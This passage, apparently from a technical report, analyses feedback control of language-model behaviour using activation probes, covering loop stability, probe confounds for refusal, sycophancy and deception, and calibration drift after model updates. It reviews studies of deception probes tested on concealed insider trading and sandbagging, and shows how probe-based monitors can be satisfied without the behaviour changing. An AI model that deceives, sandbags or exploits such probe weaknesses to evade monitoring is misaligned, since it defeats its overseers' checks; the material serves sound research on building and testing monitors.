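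z = (z₀ + L(r − b))/(1 + L)

and its distance from the setpoint has two parts:

z − r = (z₀ − r)/(1 + L) − bL/(1 + L)

The first part is what remains of the original error, and the second comes from the probe. For the biased probe in the table above, the two parts are as follows.

| Loop gain L | Remaining original error | Error from the probe | True level z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no control) | 0.600 | 0 | 0.800 |
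| 1 | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 9 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.350 |
| 99 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.305 |

As the gain rises, the controller replaces the original error with the sensor's. No gain, however high, brings the level below 0.3.

The same trade-off appears throughout control engineering, where the factor multiplying the original error, 1/(1 + L), is called the sensitivity S, and the factor multiplying the sensor's error, L/(1 + L), is called the complementary sensitivity T. Course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare show that S and T always add up to 1. A controller therefore can't make both small at once. Chen's *Principles of Feedback Design* presents this as a conflict between design goals, because suppressing disturbances requires a high loop gain and limiting the effect of sensor noise requires a low one.

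According to the MIT notes, measurement noise in physical machines tends to be fast, whereas the disturbances that matter are usually slow, so a controller can often limit the effect of noise by responding strongly to slow changes and weakly to fast ones. This doesn't help with a probe's bias. If a probe scores a user's formal style as flattery, it will probably do so for the whole conversation, and its error will change as slowly as the behaviour the controller is meant to correct.

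The best gain depends on which error is usually larger. Suppose that, over many answers, the original error z₀ − r averages zero with a standard deviation of D, and the bias averages zero with a standard deviation of B. If the two are independent, the average squared error is

(D² + L²B²)/(1 + L)²

which is smallest at L = D²/B². With D = 0.3 and B = 0.1, the best gain is 9, so the controller should correct nine tenths of the error it measures. If B is also 0.3, the best gain is 1. The typical error is then 0.21, compared with 0.3 for no control and 0.3 for full correction.

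Integral action corrects the measured error in full, which is the best policy only if the probe has no bias. To choose a better policy, the developer has to know B, which requires comparing the probe with a more reliable judge over many conversations.

### Oscillation and delay

So far the loops have all settled. Whether they do depends on the size of each correction. An integral controller updates its edit by the rule

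u ← u + k(r − y)

where k is the step size. Each update multiplies the distance between u and its final value by 1 − k(ag + c). That distance shrinks only if

0 < k(ag + c) < 2

Between 0 and 1, the edit approaches its final value smoothly. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots by less each time, and above 2, by more.

Take g = 1, c = 0 and k = 1.5. When the probe's slope a is 1, the product is 1.5 and each overshoot is half the size of the previous one. If the same probe has a slope of 1.5 in a new domain, the product rises to 2.25 and each overshoot is a quarter larger than the last. The answer would then swing between flattery and bluntness until the edit hit some limit, even though the developer had not changed the controller.

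If ag + c is negative, the reading moves the wrong way, and the controller responds by pushing harder in the same direction. The backfiring edit in the first table doesn't cause this, because its ag + c is 0.5. With a moderate step size, the loop settles at a true level of 0.92, and this error, unlike oscillation, isn't visible in the readings. A proof that a loop is stable is therefore not evidence that the behaviour is right.

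Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar condition for PID steering across layers. If A, the effect of a layer on a small difference, is a single number between 0 and 1, and K_p is at most 1, the loop with proportional and integral terms is stable when

A(1 − K_p) + AK_i < 1

With A = 0.9 and K_p = 0.5, the integral constant K_i can be as high as 0.61, but with no proportional term the limit drops to 0.11. Similarly, in their experiments a large K_i made results worse when K_p was small, and a small derivative term largely fixed the problem. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as K_i rose from 0 to 0.05 and improved little after that, so there was little reason to go near the limit.

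Delay makes the condition stricter. If the reading reflects the edit from d tokens earlier, the upper limit on k(ag + c) falls from 2 to 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)). The limit is 1 for a delay of one token and about 0.15 for ten. Flattery may be recognisable only once a phrase is complete, so a controller that waits for the whole phrase has to make small corrections and may need dozens of tokens to complete the adjustment.

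The direct effect, by contrast, is immediate. If c is much larger than g, the loop can take large steps and still reach its setpoint quickly and smoothly. A probe reading that settles this way could therefore mean that the controller is mostly changing the reading directly, rather than by changing the behaviour.

### Noise, switching and extreme scores

Random noise is easier to deal with than bias because it averages out when the controller's step size is small. With a = g = 1, c = 0 and noise that is independent from one token to the next, a step size of 0.2 produces fluctuations in behaviour about a third as large as the noise. At a step size of 1.5, the fluctuations are 1.7 times as large as the noise. A bias passes through in full at either step size.

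Derivative action amplifies noise because it responds to the difference between consecutive readings. Suppose the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1 and sycophancy is rising by 0.01 per token. The noise in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 14 times the change the derivative term is supposed to detect.

Smoothing makes a real change in the readings much easier to detect. If the controller compares the average of the last ten readings with the average of the ten before, the true change is 0.1 and the noise is only 0.045. But the controller then responds about ten tokens late, which lowers the largest safe step size, so noise in the probe slows the controller even if the probe is right on average.

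A rule that switches steering on above a threshold can also fail by switching it on and off repeatedly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, the reading is 0.6 without steering, and steering lowers it to 0.3. A controller that checks at every token switches steering on at 0.6, off at 0.3, and on again when the reading returns to 0.6, so the model alternates between steered and unsteered tokens. Noise has the same effect when the reading stays close to the threshold.

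The standard remedy is hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for switching steering off than for switching it on. Here, switching on above 0.55 and off below 0.25 would keep steering on. However, steering may then continue for some time after it is no longer needed.

Control also becomes harder when the controller uses the sigmoid of the raw reading. Raw readings of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, so a proportional controller with a setpoint of 0.5 would apply almost the same correction to both, although the second raw reading must fall twice as far.

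The sigmoid also changes the probe's slope, which is about 14 times larger at a raw reading of 0 than at 4. A step size that removes a fifth of the error per update at 4 would give a product of 2.8 at 0, above the stability limit. The controller would respond slowly far from its target and become unstable close to it. Using the raw reading, as RAPTOR does, avoids this problem.

### Limits on edit strength

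In the model, doubling an edit doubles its effect on behaviour, but this holds at best for small edits. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) analysed the effect of mean-difference steering across the whole range of strengths, using a simplified next-word predictor in which each concept is a separate set of words. They then tested the results on 11 language models with 12 concepts, including sycophancy.

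The probability that the output contains the concept mostly follows an S-shaped curve as the edit strength increases, so g is largest in the middle of the curve and shrinks towards zero at high strengths. A controller that is still short of its setpoint on the flat part of the curve will keep enlarging the edit with very little effect.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the damage by cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. For weak edits, the increase in cross-entropy is proportional to the square of the edit's strength, so doubling the strength quadruples the damage.

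This weakens one argument for measured corrections. In the earlier example of three answers, the controller's edits of 5, 1 and 0 totalled 6, while three fixed edits of 3 totalled 9. But the sums of the squares are 26 and 27, so the damage is almost the same if all three answers are equally sensitive. The controller still brings every answer within the limit, whereas a fixed edit would have to lower all three by 5 to do that, for a sum of squares of 75.

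Because damage to the text grows with the square of the edit's size, oscillation and noise can also make the text worse even when the average correction is right. An edit that averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 does twice the damage of a steady edit of 0.5.

At very large steering strengths, the model stops responding to the prompt. Transformers rescale each hidden state before using it, so a large enough added vector leaves almost nothing of the original state. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the next-word probabilities then depend only on the steering vector. When they steered towards sycophancy at a strength of 200, the ten most probable next tokens included words such as "brilliant", "superior" and "impeccable". For some concepts and layers, strong steering instead made punctuation the most probable output, and the text degenerated. More steering can then make the concept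 less frequent in the text, even though the raw probe reading taken straight after the edit still rises by c for every unit of strength.

Skifstad and colleagues found signs of the same problem in closed-loop steering. Their Setpoint-PID controller caused large increases in perplexity more often than LQR did, especially in small models. On Llama-3.2-1B, Setpoint-PID couldn't match LQR's reduction in toxicity without making the text much less natural. LQR's penalty for large edits probably explains some of the difference.

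Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest steering strength at which the model still works properly, then choosing the best strength below it that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. They also found that as the strength increases, the probability of most words rises to a peak and then falls. In their theory, the position of the peak depends on the prompt. This supports adapting the strength to each conversation, as feedback controllers do, but within a fixed maximum.

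With a maximum in place, the controller will sometimes fail to reach its setpoint. Its integral term should then stop accumulating, as it does in COMPASS. A developer could treat a controller stuck at its maximum as an alarm and send the conversation to a slower check. However, the alarm would not catch a weak edit with a large direct effect, because the controller would then reach its setpoint easily.

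### What has to be measured

The same algebra applies to good and bad probes, so the case for feedback control depends on the values in real models. The first step is to establish what y measures. If a sycophancy probe mainly detects apologetic wording, its slope for sycophancy may be close to zero, and the controller will regulate that wording instead.

Even if a probe measures the right concept, the developer estimates a and b on particular data, and those estimates may not hold for other users, topics or languages. The developer also has to compare g with c, using a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the probe. All of these values might change once a controller or a training process optimises the reading, because there may be easier ways to change the reading than by changing the behaviour.

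## Whether a probe measures the concept or something that accompanies it

A probe can score well on test data without detecting the intended concept. Suppose that in the examples used to train and test a refusal probe, the model refuses nearly every question about weapons and answers nearly everything else. A probe that only detects weapons would then score almost as well as one that detects refusal. In use, 100 of every 1,000 requests might concern weapons, and the model might refuse only 30 of those 100. The weapons probe would flag all 100, so a controller that uses it to steer away from refusal would also edit the 70 answers that were not refusals.

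A confound is a feature, such as the topic here, that accompanies the concept in the data and can raise the probe's reading by itself. Another, simpler explanation for high accuracy is that a probe with enough weights can fit even meaningless labels.

### When any labels will do

A probe can usually fit any labels if each hidden state has at least as many entries as there are examples. The table below shows three texts with three-entry hidden states, labelled once by whether the model refused and once by coin toss.

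| Hidden state | Refused? | Reading, refusal probe | Coin | Reading, coin probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | yes | 1 | tails | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | no | −1 | heads | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | yes | 1 | heads | 1 |

The refusal probe has weights (1.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the coin probe has weights (−0.5, 1.5, −0.5). Both are perfectly accurate on these texts. For a fourth text with the hidden state (0, 1, 0), the coin probe returns 1.5, its highest reading so far, but this doesn't help predict the next toss. A perfectly accurate probe exists for each of the eight ways of labelling the three texts, because finding the weights means solving three equations with three unknowns.

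Collecting more examples solves this problem only slowly. A linear probe with a constant term, trained on hidden states of 4,096 entries, has an even chance of perfectly separating 8,194 examples labelled by coin toss, provided the hidden states have no special arrangement.

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) showed the effect in real models. Frank fitted linear probes to 48 prompts, half about topics politically sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square, and half about comparable topics elsewhere. The probes were 100% accurate on these training prompts at every layer tested, in nine open models from five developers. But null probes, trained on unrelated pairs of topics such as food and technology, were also 100% accurate in the two models where Frank ran them. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were 100% accurate too in Qwen3-8B, from layer 3 onward.

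On held-out prompts, accuracy with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, while accuracy with the true labels was between 73% and 100% across eight models.

Estimating a direction from too few prompts can also distort it. Frank compared each model's direction for political sensitivity with its direction for harmful requests. With eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, the two directions in Yi-1.5-9B had a cosine similarity of 0.83, which suggested that the model represents the two concepts similarly. With 120 pairs, the similarity was 0.06. He recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons.

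Held-out examples don't catch every kind of memorisation, because the same words can occur in the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes identified the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

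| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network gained only 0.1 percentage points on the real task and was far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A developer who picks the layer with the highest accuracy may therefore be picking the one where individual words are easiest to recognise.

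*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to the design of this control task. In real English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, which isn't true of any real language task. The objection is fair, and it means that selectivity measures a probe's tendency to memorise words, so high selectivity doesn't rule out other confounds.

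A control can instead target another confound, such as position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning into another run will work there. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Position predicts the shuffled and real labels equally well, so any advantage on the real labels must come from something else. On average, the AUROC was 0.28 higher with the real labels in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 higher in Qwen 2.5 7B.

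The developer of the refusal probe could likewise shuffle the labels within each topic. If the model refuses 80% of the questions about weapons and 5% of those about cooking, the shuffled labels keep both rates, so a probe that only detects the topic would score as well on them as on the real labels.

### Detecting a topic and refusing it

Frank also used a stricter test, training the probe on five of the six sensitive topics and classifying prompts from the sixth. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 94% and 100%, but the best layer was chosen using the same results, which favours the probes. Accuracy averaged over a band of middle and late layers fixed in advance was 79% for GLM-4-9B and 83% for Phi-4-mini, though for most other models accuracy fell only slightly. The test groups were also very small.

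These probes evidently learned more than a list of topics. But all six topics concern China, so a probe that detects Chinese politics in general would pass a test on a held-out category without representing sensitivity. Holding out a category can reveal only confounds that differ between categories.

Even an accurate probe for sensitive topics doesn't predict how a model will respond to them. Frank had people review four models' answers to 32 sensitive prompts in Chinese. An answer could belong to more than one category.

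| Model | Probe accuracy, held-out topics | Refused | Propaganda | Accurate | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 94% | 3% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 94% | 0% | 78% | 0% | 41% |
| GLM-4-9B | 95% | 12% | 0% | 88% | 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 99% | 0% | 9% | 34% | 59% |

Refusal also depended on the language of the question. GLM-Z1 answered all 32 prompts when asked in English but refused some of them when asked in Chinese. Yi-1.5-9B never refused a political question in English, although probes detected the topic in its hidden states. Frank left Yi-1.5-9B out of his main results because of problems with the data.

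Frank describes the step from detecting a topic to acting on it as a learned routing policy, which differs between models. Whatever the mechanism, a probe trained on sensitive and ordinary prompts can be a good detector of sensitivity and a poor detector of refusal. It would also miss the change Frank found across generations of Qwen models, in which refusals of Chinese-language political questions fell from 25% to zero while answers became more slanted. (A judge model scored the slant, and Frank found that such judges report political evasion two to three times as often as people do.)

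### What deception probes detect

Researchers have tested deception probes for confounds more thoroughly than other probes. These probes are also relevant to sycophancy, since deceptive and sycophantic outputs may both include claims that the model has evidence against.

Many of the studies build on *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In one version of the paper's method, a model processes the same true statement after being told to be honest and after being told to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two cases apart. The aim is to capture the intention to deceive without relying on the content of the statement. The probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).

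Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained similar probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model, which was told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. On new questions of the same kind, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's, a robot's or a poet's. Averaged over the styles, the AUROC fell to 0.65 for the model with 1 billion parameters, 0.76 for 4 billion, 0.61 for 12 billion and 0.49 for 27 billion.

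Kumar argues that the probes had learned small differences in style between honest and deceptive answers, and that the new instructions overwrote those differences. Larger models follow style instructions more closely, which might explain why the largest did worst.

To repair the probes, Kumar added training examples in four of the styles and tested on the other four.

| Model | Trained on neutral answers only | Four styles added |
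|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Kumar concludes that the collapse was an artefact of narrow training data. The evidence only partly supports this, because on the 27B model the probe collapsed to 0.49 at layer 27, but Kumar tested the repair at layer 34. At layer 34 even the probe trained on neutral answers scored 0.921, so most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The extra styles removed about three quarters of the remaining shortfall. Probes at both layers scored almost perfectly on neutral answers, so a developer who validated only on those could not have known which layer would fail.

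A second problem is that in 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly anyway. The probes scored these failed lies as highly as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998 respectively on the 4B model. They therefore detect that the model is working under an instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that this could still be useful for flagging intent, even when the answer is true. It would be less useful to a controller, which would keep correcting an answer that was already honest.

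Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu told the model to be sycophantic when computing their sycophancy direction. A probe trained this way could have the same flaw, because users rarely give such an instruction. A developer can check by testing the probe on runs in which the model ignored the instruction.

Kumar's probes also transferred badly between kinds of deception. On the 27B model, the probe trained on instructed lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, a set of cases in which the model's answer contradicts its estimated belief. That is far worse than guessing. In a feedback loop, it corresponds to a negative slope, so the controller would have to make answers more deceptive to lower the probe's reading.

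### One probe or several

If probes depend this much on the instructions used in training, better instructions might produce a better probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC, and each other factor for less than 3%. The instructions also accounted for 71% on Llama 3.3 70B.

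Researchers wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing and concealment, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The generic probe, trained with instructions to be honest or deceptive, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement raised the average to 0.721, and using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

The larger gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset using the test results, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually above that probe's true performance. Nearly a third of the average gain also came from one dataset, part of MASK, where the generic probe scored 0.374 and the best type-specific probe scored 0.697.

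Two further checks suggest that matching the probe to the type of deception does help. The type-specific probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance. On artificial datasets made for each type of deception, the matched probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases. But it was among the top three probes in only 8 of them, so the types overlap a good deal, and a developer might need several deception probes but probably not 16.

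The generic probe's errors give some idea of what it had learned. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before two crashes, the model answered truthfully. The generic probe scored the answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on instructions about overt lies scored it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe responds to telling the truth when the role calls for a lie. If so, a controller using it would push the spokesperson away from the honest answer.

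The training text may add another confound. Natarajan and colleagues inserted a factual statement as the model's reply (off-policy text) instead of letting the model write one (on-policy text). A model that reads a prepared lie may be in a different state from one that composes a lie. A true statement is also less expected after an instruction to deceive, so a probe could learn to detect the mismatch between instruction and statement. The researchers dropped the last five tokens of each statement so that the remaining text ended before it was clear whether the statement was true, which should reduce this problem.

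The test responses were on-policy. Probes trained on each test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Those probes also had training data that matched the test in topic and format, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of off-policy text. To isolate it, a comparison would need to keep the scenarios the same and change only the source of the responses.

### Finding the part that transfers

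The hidden states seem to contain information that the probes do not use in new settings. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to find it. They trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on other kinds of deception. Its AUROC was 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging.

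They then described the hidden states by their principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training examples vary along them. They added components one at a time from the first 100, each time choosing the one that most improved the score on the new dataset, but still learned the weights only from the role-playing data. With about 15 components, the AUROC rose to 0.929 on insider trading and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to that of a probe trained on the new data. So the role-playing data were enough to train a good probe when it was restricted to these few components.

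The search needed labelled examples from the new setting, which a developer often won't have. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred about as badly as the full probe. Yoo and Skapars therefore showed a language model the role-playing examples at both ends of each component and asked it to rate how general the contrast was. A probe using the 19 highest-rated components scored 0.881 on insider trading and 0.662 on sandbagging, which closed 78% and 25% of the gap to the search. A third test was uninformative because the original probe already did well on it.

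The experiment used one model and one training dataset, so the method needs more testing. The sandbagging result is a warning for controllers in particular, because a developer who picked the components this way would have had no sign before collecting labels that the probe still worked poorly there.

### Likely confounds for refusal and sycophancy

The deception results suggest checking refusal probes for confounds too, most obviously the topic and wording of the request. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious prompts. When the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset, the probes were at least 99% accurate on four collections of malicious prompts, but only 18% to 37% accurate on cleaned versions that controlled for surface patterns. The paper attributes the failure to patterns in how malicious requests are phrased as instructions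 and to words that often occur in them.

Length is another likely confound, since refusals tend to be short. If refusals in the training set average 40 tokens and answers average 300, token count alone could separate most of them. A probe at the last token might be detecting that token's position in the reply, and a mean-pooled probe gives the opening words more weight in a short reply. Probes applied to the prompt, before the answer starts, avoid this confound but not the others.

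For sycophancy, the most important confound is justified agreement with a user who is right. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* addresses this by including such agreement in its training data, where it makes up 29% of the non-sycophantic examples. The probe reads only the model's reply, because reading the user's claim would let it detect false claims directly.

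A model can also agree with a user because it would express the same opinion anyway. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 25 topics, with users stating opposite sides of each in separate conversations. The model agreed 90% of the time when the user preferred books to films, and disagreed about as often when the user preferred films. On tea and coffee, it agreed with whichever drink the user preferred. A label based on only one side of each topic would count the model's agreement in both cases as sycophancy.

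Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy, because human judgements of sycophancy partly depend on it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that chatbots people rated as more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic and agreeable. A probe trained on such ratings might detect warmth rather than sycophancy, even if every rater was careful.

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), each sycophancy benchmark fixes the number of turns, the kind of objection and whether the user names an answer. A probe trained on one benchmark might therefore work only when users object the way they do in that benchmark. Genadi and colleagues trained their probe on only one kind of objection.

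| Concept | Possible confound | Test cases that expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Dangerous topic | Dangerous requests the model answered, and harmless ones it refused |
| Refusal | Wording of the request | Harmless requests with the same phrasing and trigger words |
| Refusal | Polite apology | Blunt refusals, and answers that apologise for a typing error |
| Refusal | Length | Long refusals and one-line answers |
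| Sycophancy | Agreement with a correct user | The same kind of agreement when the user's claim is true |
| Sycophancy | The model's own opinion | The same question from a user with the opposite view |
| Sycophancy | Warmth or politeness | Friendly corrections, and curt agreement with false claims |
| Sycophancy | Instruction to flatter | Honest answers given despite the instruction |
| Sycophancy | Form of the objection | Objections with new wording, at different points in the conversation |
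| Sycophancy | Length | Brief flattery and long candid answers |

### How to test a particular probe

The best test varies the concept and the confound independently. Suppose a developer collects four groups of replies for a sycophancy probe and finds these average raw readings:

| | Warm | Curt |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| Honest | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The probe responds to sycophancy, but it responds more to warmth. Sycophancy raises the reading by 1.2 when warmth is held constant, and warmth raises it by 1.6 when sycophancy is held constant.

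Ordinary test data would hide this. If readings within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the probe separates warm sycophantic replies from curt honest ones with an AUROC of almost exactly 1. Among warm replies alone, the AUROC is 0.96. But when the sycophantic replies are curt and the honest ones warm, it drops to 0.29, because the average honest reply scores higher than the average sycophantic one.

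A controller could lower the probe's reading without reducing sycophancy, even if nobody designed it to. For example, if the reading starts at 3.0 and the setpoint is 1.4, the controller could reach the setpoint by making the reply curt but no less sycophantic.

The test needs only 50 replies in each of the four groups to estimate both effects to within about 0.14. If warmth has a large effect, adding all four groups to the training data should reduce it, and the developer can check this on new replies from other sources. The replies should come from the model itself, in conversations where nobody told it to flatter the user, because Kumar's results show how easily a probe can learn to detect that instruction.

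If a simple text classifier that counts words predicts the labels as well as a probe does, there is little evidence that the probe has learned anything beyond wording. But beating the classifier doesn't establish that the probe measures the concept. On the two larger Gemma models, Kumar's text classifier did worse than guessing on neutral answers, yet the probes still failed when the style changed.

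Steering along the direction doesn't settle the question either. When Frank removed the political direction from Qwen3-8B, the refusals stopped, so the direction affected behaviour. But 39% of the model's answers then described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen Square, so the direction evidently also carried information about the events.

No finite list of tests can rule out every confound. Large and varied training sets, such as the one Hollinsworth and colleagues used, make it less likely that a single shortcut works across all the examples. Using a probe in a controller requires stronger evidence than using it as an alarm, especially about features that the controller's own edits can change. If steering against sycophancy also makes replies colder or shorter, the developer has to know how much of the drop in the probe's reading comes from those changes.

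## Whether scores and thresholds keep their meaning in new settings

Even a probe that measures the right concept can cause a controller to make errors. A developer chooses a threshold or setpoint using data from particular users, languages and one version of the model. If the same behaviour later produces higher readings, the controller will change answers that were fine, and the developer won't be able to detect the mistake from the readings alone.

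### The same ranking with a different error rate

Suppose a sycophancy probe's raw readings follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest answers and on 3 for sycophantic ones. The developer sets the threshold at 1.64, which 5% of honest answers exceed. Then a change, such as a new topic, shifts every reading by the same amount.

| Change in every reading | AUROC | Sycophantic answers caught | Honest answers flagged |
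|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 64% | 0.4% |
| none | 0.98 | 91% | 5% |
| +1 | 0.98 | 99% | 26% |

Neither shift changes AUROC, because the answers stay in the same order. But after the upward shift, a controller that steers whenever the score is above the threshold would edit five times as many honest answers as before. After the downward shift, it would fail to edit more than a third of the sycophantic ones.

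Updating a model can change how often a probe with a fixed threshold flags harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the model with a later release and kept the same probe and threshold. Across 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

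The largest rise, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when the chat version of Mistral-7B replaced the base model. The update from the first chat version to the second had the opposite effect, reducing the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%, although its AUROC was still 0.97. Updates from a base model to a chat model raised the rate most often, but Shire and Kim tested most of the other updates with a different prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the reason.

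A developer who checks only AUROC would miss nearly all of this. When Shire and Kim applied the AUROC-based criteria from Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, none of the 18 probes was classed as out of date. Ranking can also fail. Duan found that fine-tuning a model often spoils a frozen probe, while quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, mostly leaves it intact. After fine-tuning, the hidden states usually still contain the signal, but the old direction no longer lines up with it, so moving the threshold can't repair the probe.

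### Calibration curves and their summary

Calibration matters more for a graded controller, such as one that intervenes more strongly as the probe's score rises, than for a controller with a single threshold, because the graded controller uses the whole scale.

To draw a calibration curve, one groups examples with similar scores into bins and plots each bin's average score against the share of its examples that are positive. A perfectly calibrated probe gives a diagonal line. Points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high, and points above it mean that they are too low. Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

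ECE = Σ_k (n_k/n) |share positive in bin k − average score in bin k|

Here is an example with 1,000 answers.

| Average score | Answers | Share positive | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.12. This average does not show that the largest gap is at the top of the scale, where a controller makes its largest edits.

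*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that ECE also depends on the choice of bins and can be substantially biased. For example, if a bin holds ten answers that each have a true probability of 0.5, the share of positives will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, so even perfect scores appear miscalibrated. A useless probe can also have an ECE of zero if, for instance, 1% of answers are sycophantic and it gives every answer a score of 0.01. The paper therefore relies mainly on log loss and on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 or 0), because these also penalise scores that don't separate the classes.

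McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, published calibration curves for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations to estimate whether a conversation could lead to serious harm, then tested them on six other datasets, which included medical notes and posts about mental health. Average AUROC was above 0.91, but most curves lay above the diagonal, so the probes underestimated the stakes compared with GPT-4o's labels. Calibration was worst on the mental health posts and on a set of medical dialogues with only 86 test examples.

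McKenzie and colleagues knew that a probe score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest uncertainty, so when they combined a probe with a slower language model, they sent the language model the conversations with scores closest to the median. Using the median made sense because half of each test set was high-stakes. In ordinary traffic the median conversation is probably harmless, and they don't recommend the rule for deployment.

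### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration leaves the probe alone and converts its readings into better probabilities, using labelled examples that the probe did not train on. Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, fits two numbers, A and B:

p = σ(As + B)

In Platt scaling, A stretches or compresses the raw reading s, and B shifts it. Temperature scaling fits only A. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can fit any step function that never decreases as the reading rises. For example, if four answers in order of their readings have the labels 0, 1, 0 and 1, it assigns them probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The two middle answers share a probability because their labels were out of order. The top reading gets a probability of 1 on the evidence of a single example, which is why isotonic regression needs more data than Platt scaling.

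Isotonic regression also suits an alarm better than a feedback controller, because its output changes in steps. Within a step, the reading stays the same when behaviour changes, so a controller would have no guidance. At the edge of a step, a tiny change makes the reading jump, and the controller could overshoot.

Platt scaling with a positive slope leaves the ranking of scores unchanged, and isotonic regression changes it only by creating ties. Because AUROC depends only on that ranking, it is of little use for judging whether a probe needs recalibration or whether recalibration worked.

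### When the concept is rare

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but in use the concept may be rare. If everything else stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the correction. Let p be the probe's score, π₀ the share of positives in the calibration data and π the share in use. The corrected odds are

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)]

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. With balanced calibration data, π₀/(1 − π₀) is 1. If 1% of answers in use are sycophantic, π/(1 − π) is 1/99, so the corrected odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11. The corrected probability that the answer is sycophantic is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083.

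| Share of positives in use | What a score of 0.9 means |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 |

When 1% of answers are sycophantic, the correction subtracts 4.6 from the raw reading, which is Platt scaling with A = 1 and B = −4.6. An answer is then more likely than not to be sycophantic only if it scores above 0.99. A controller that pushes in proportion to the uncorrected score would push an answer that scores 0.9 about eleven times as hard as it would using the corrected probability.

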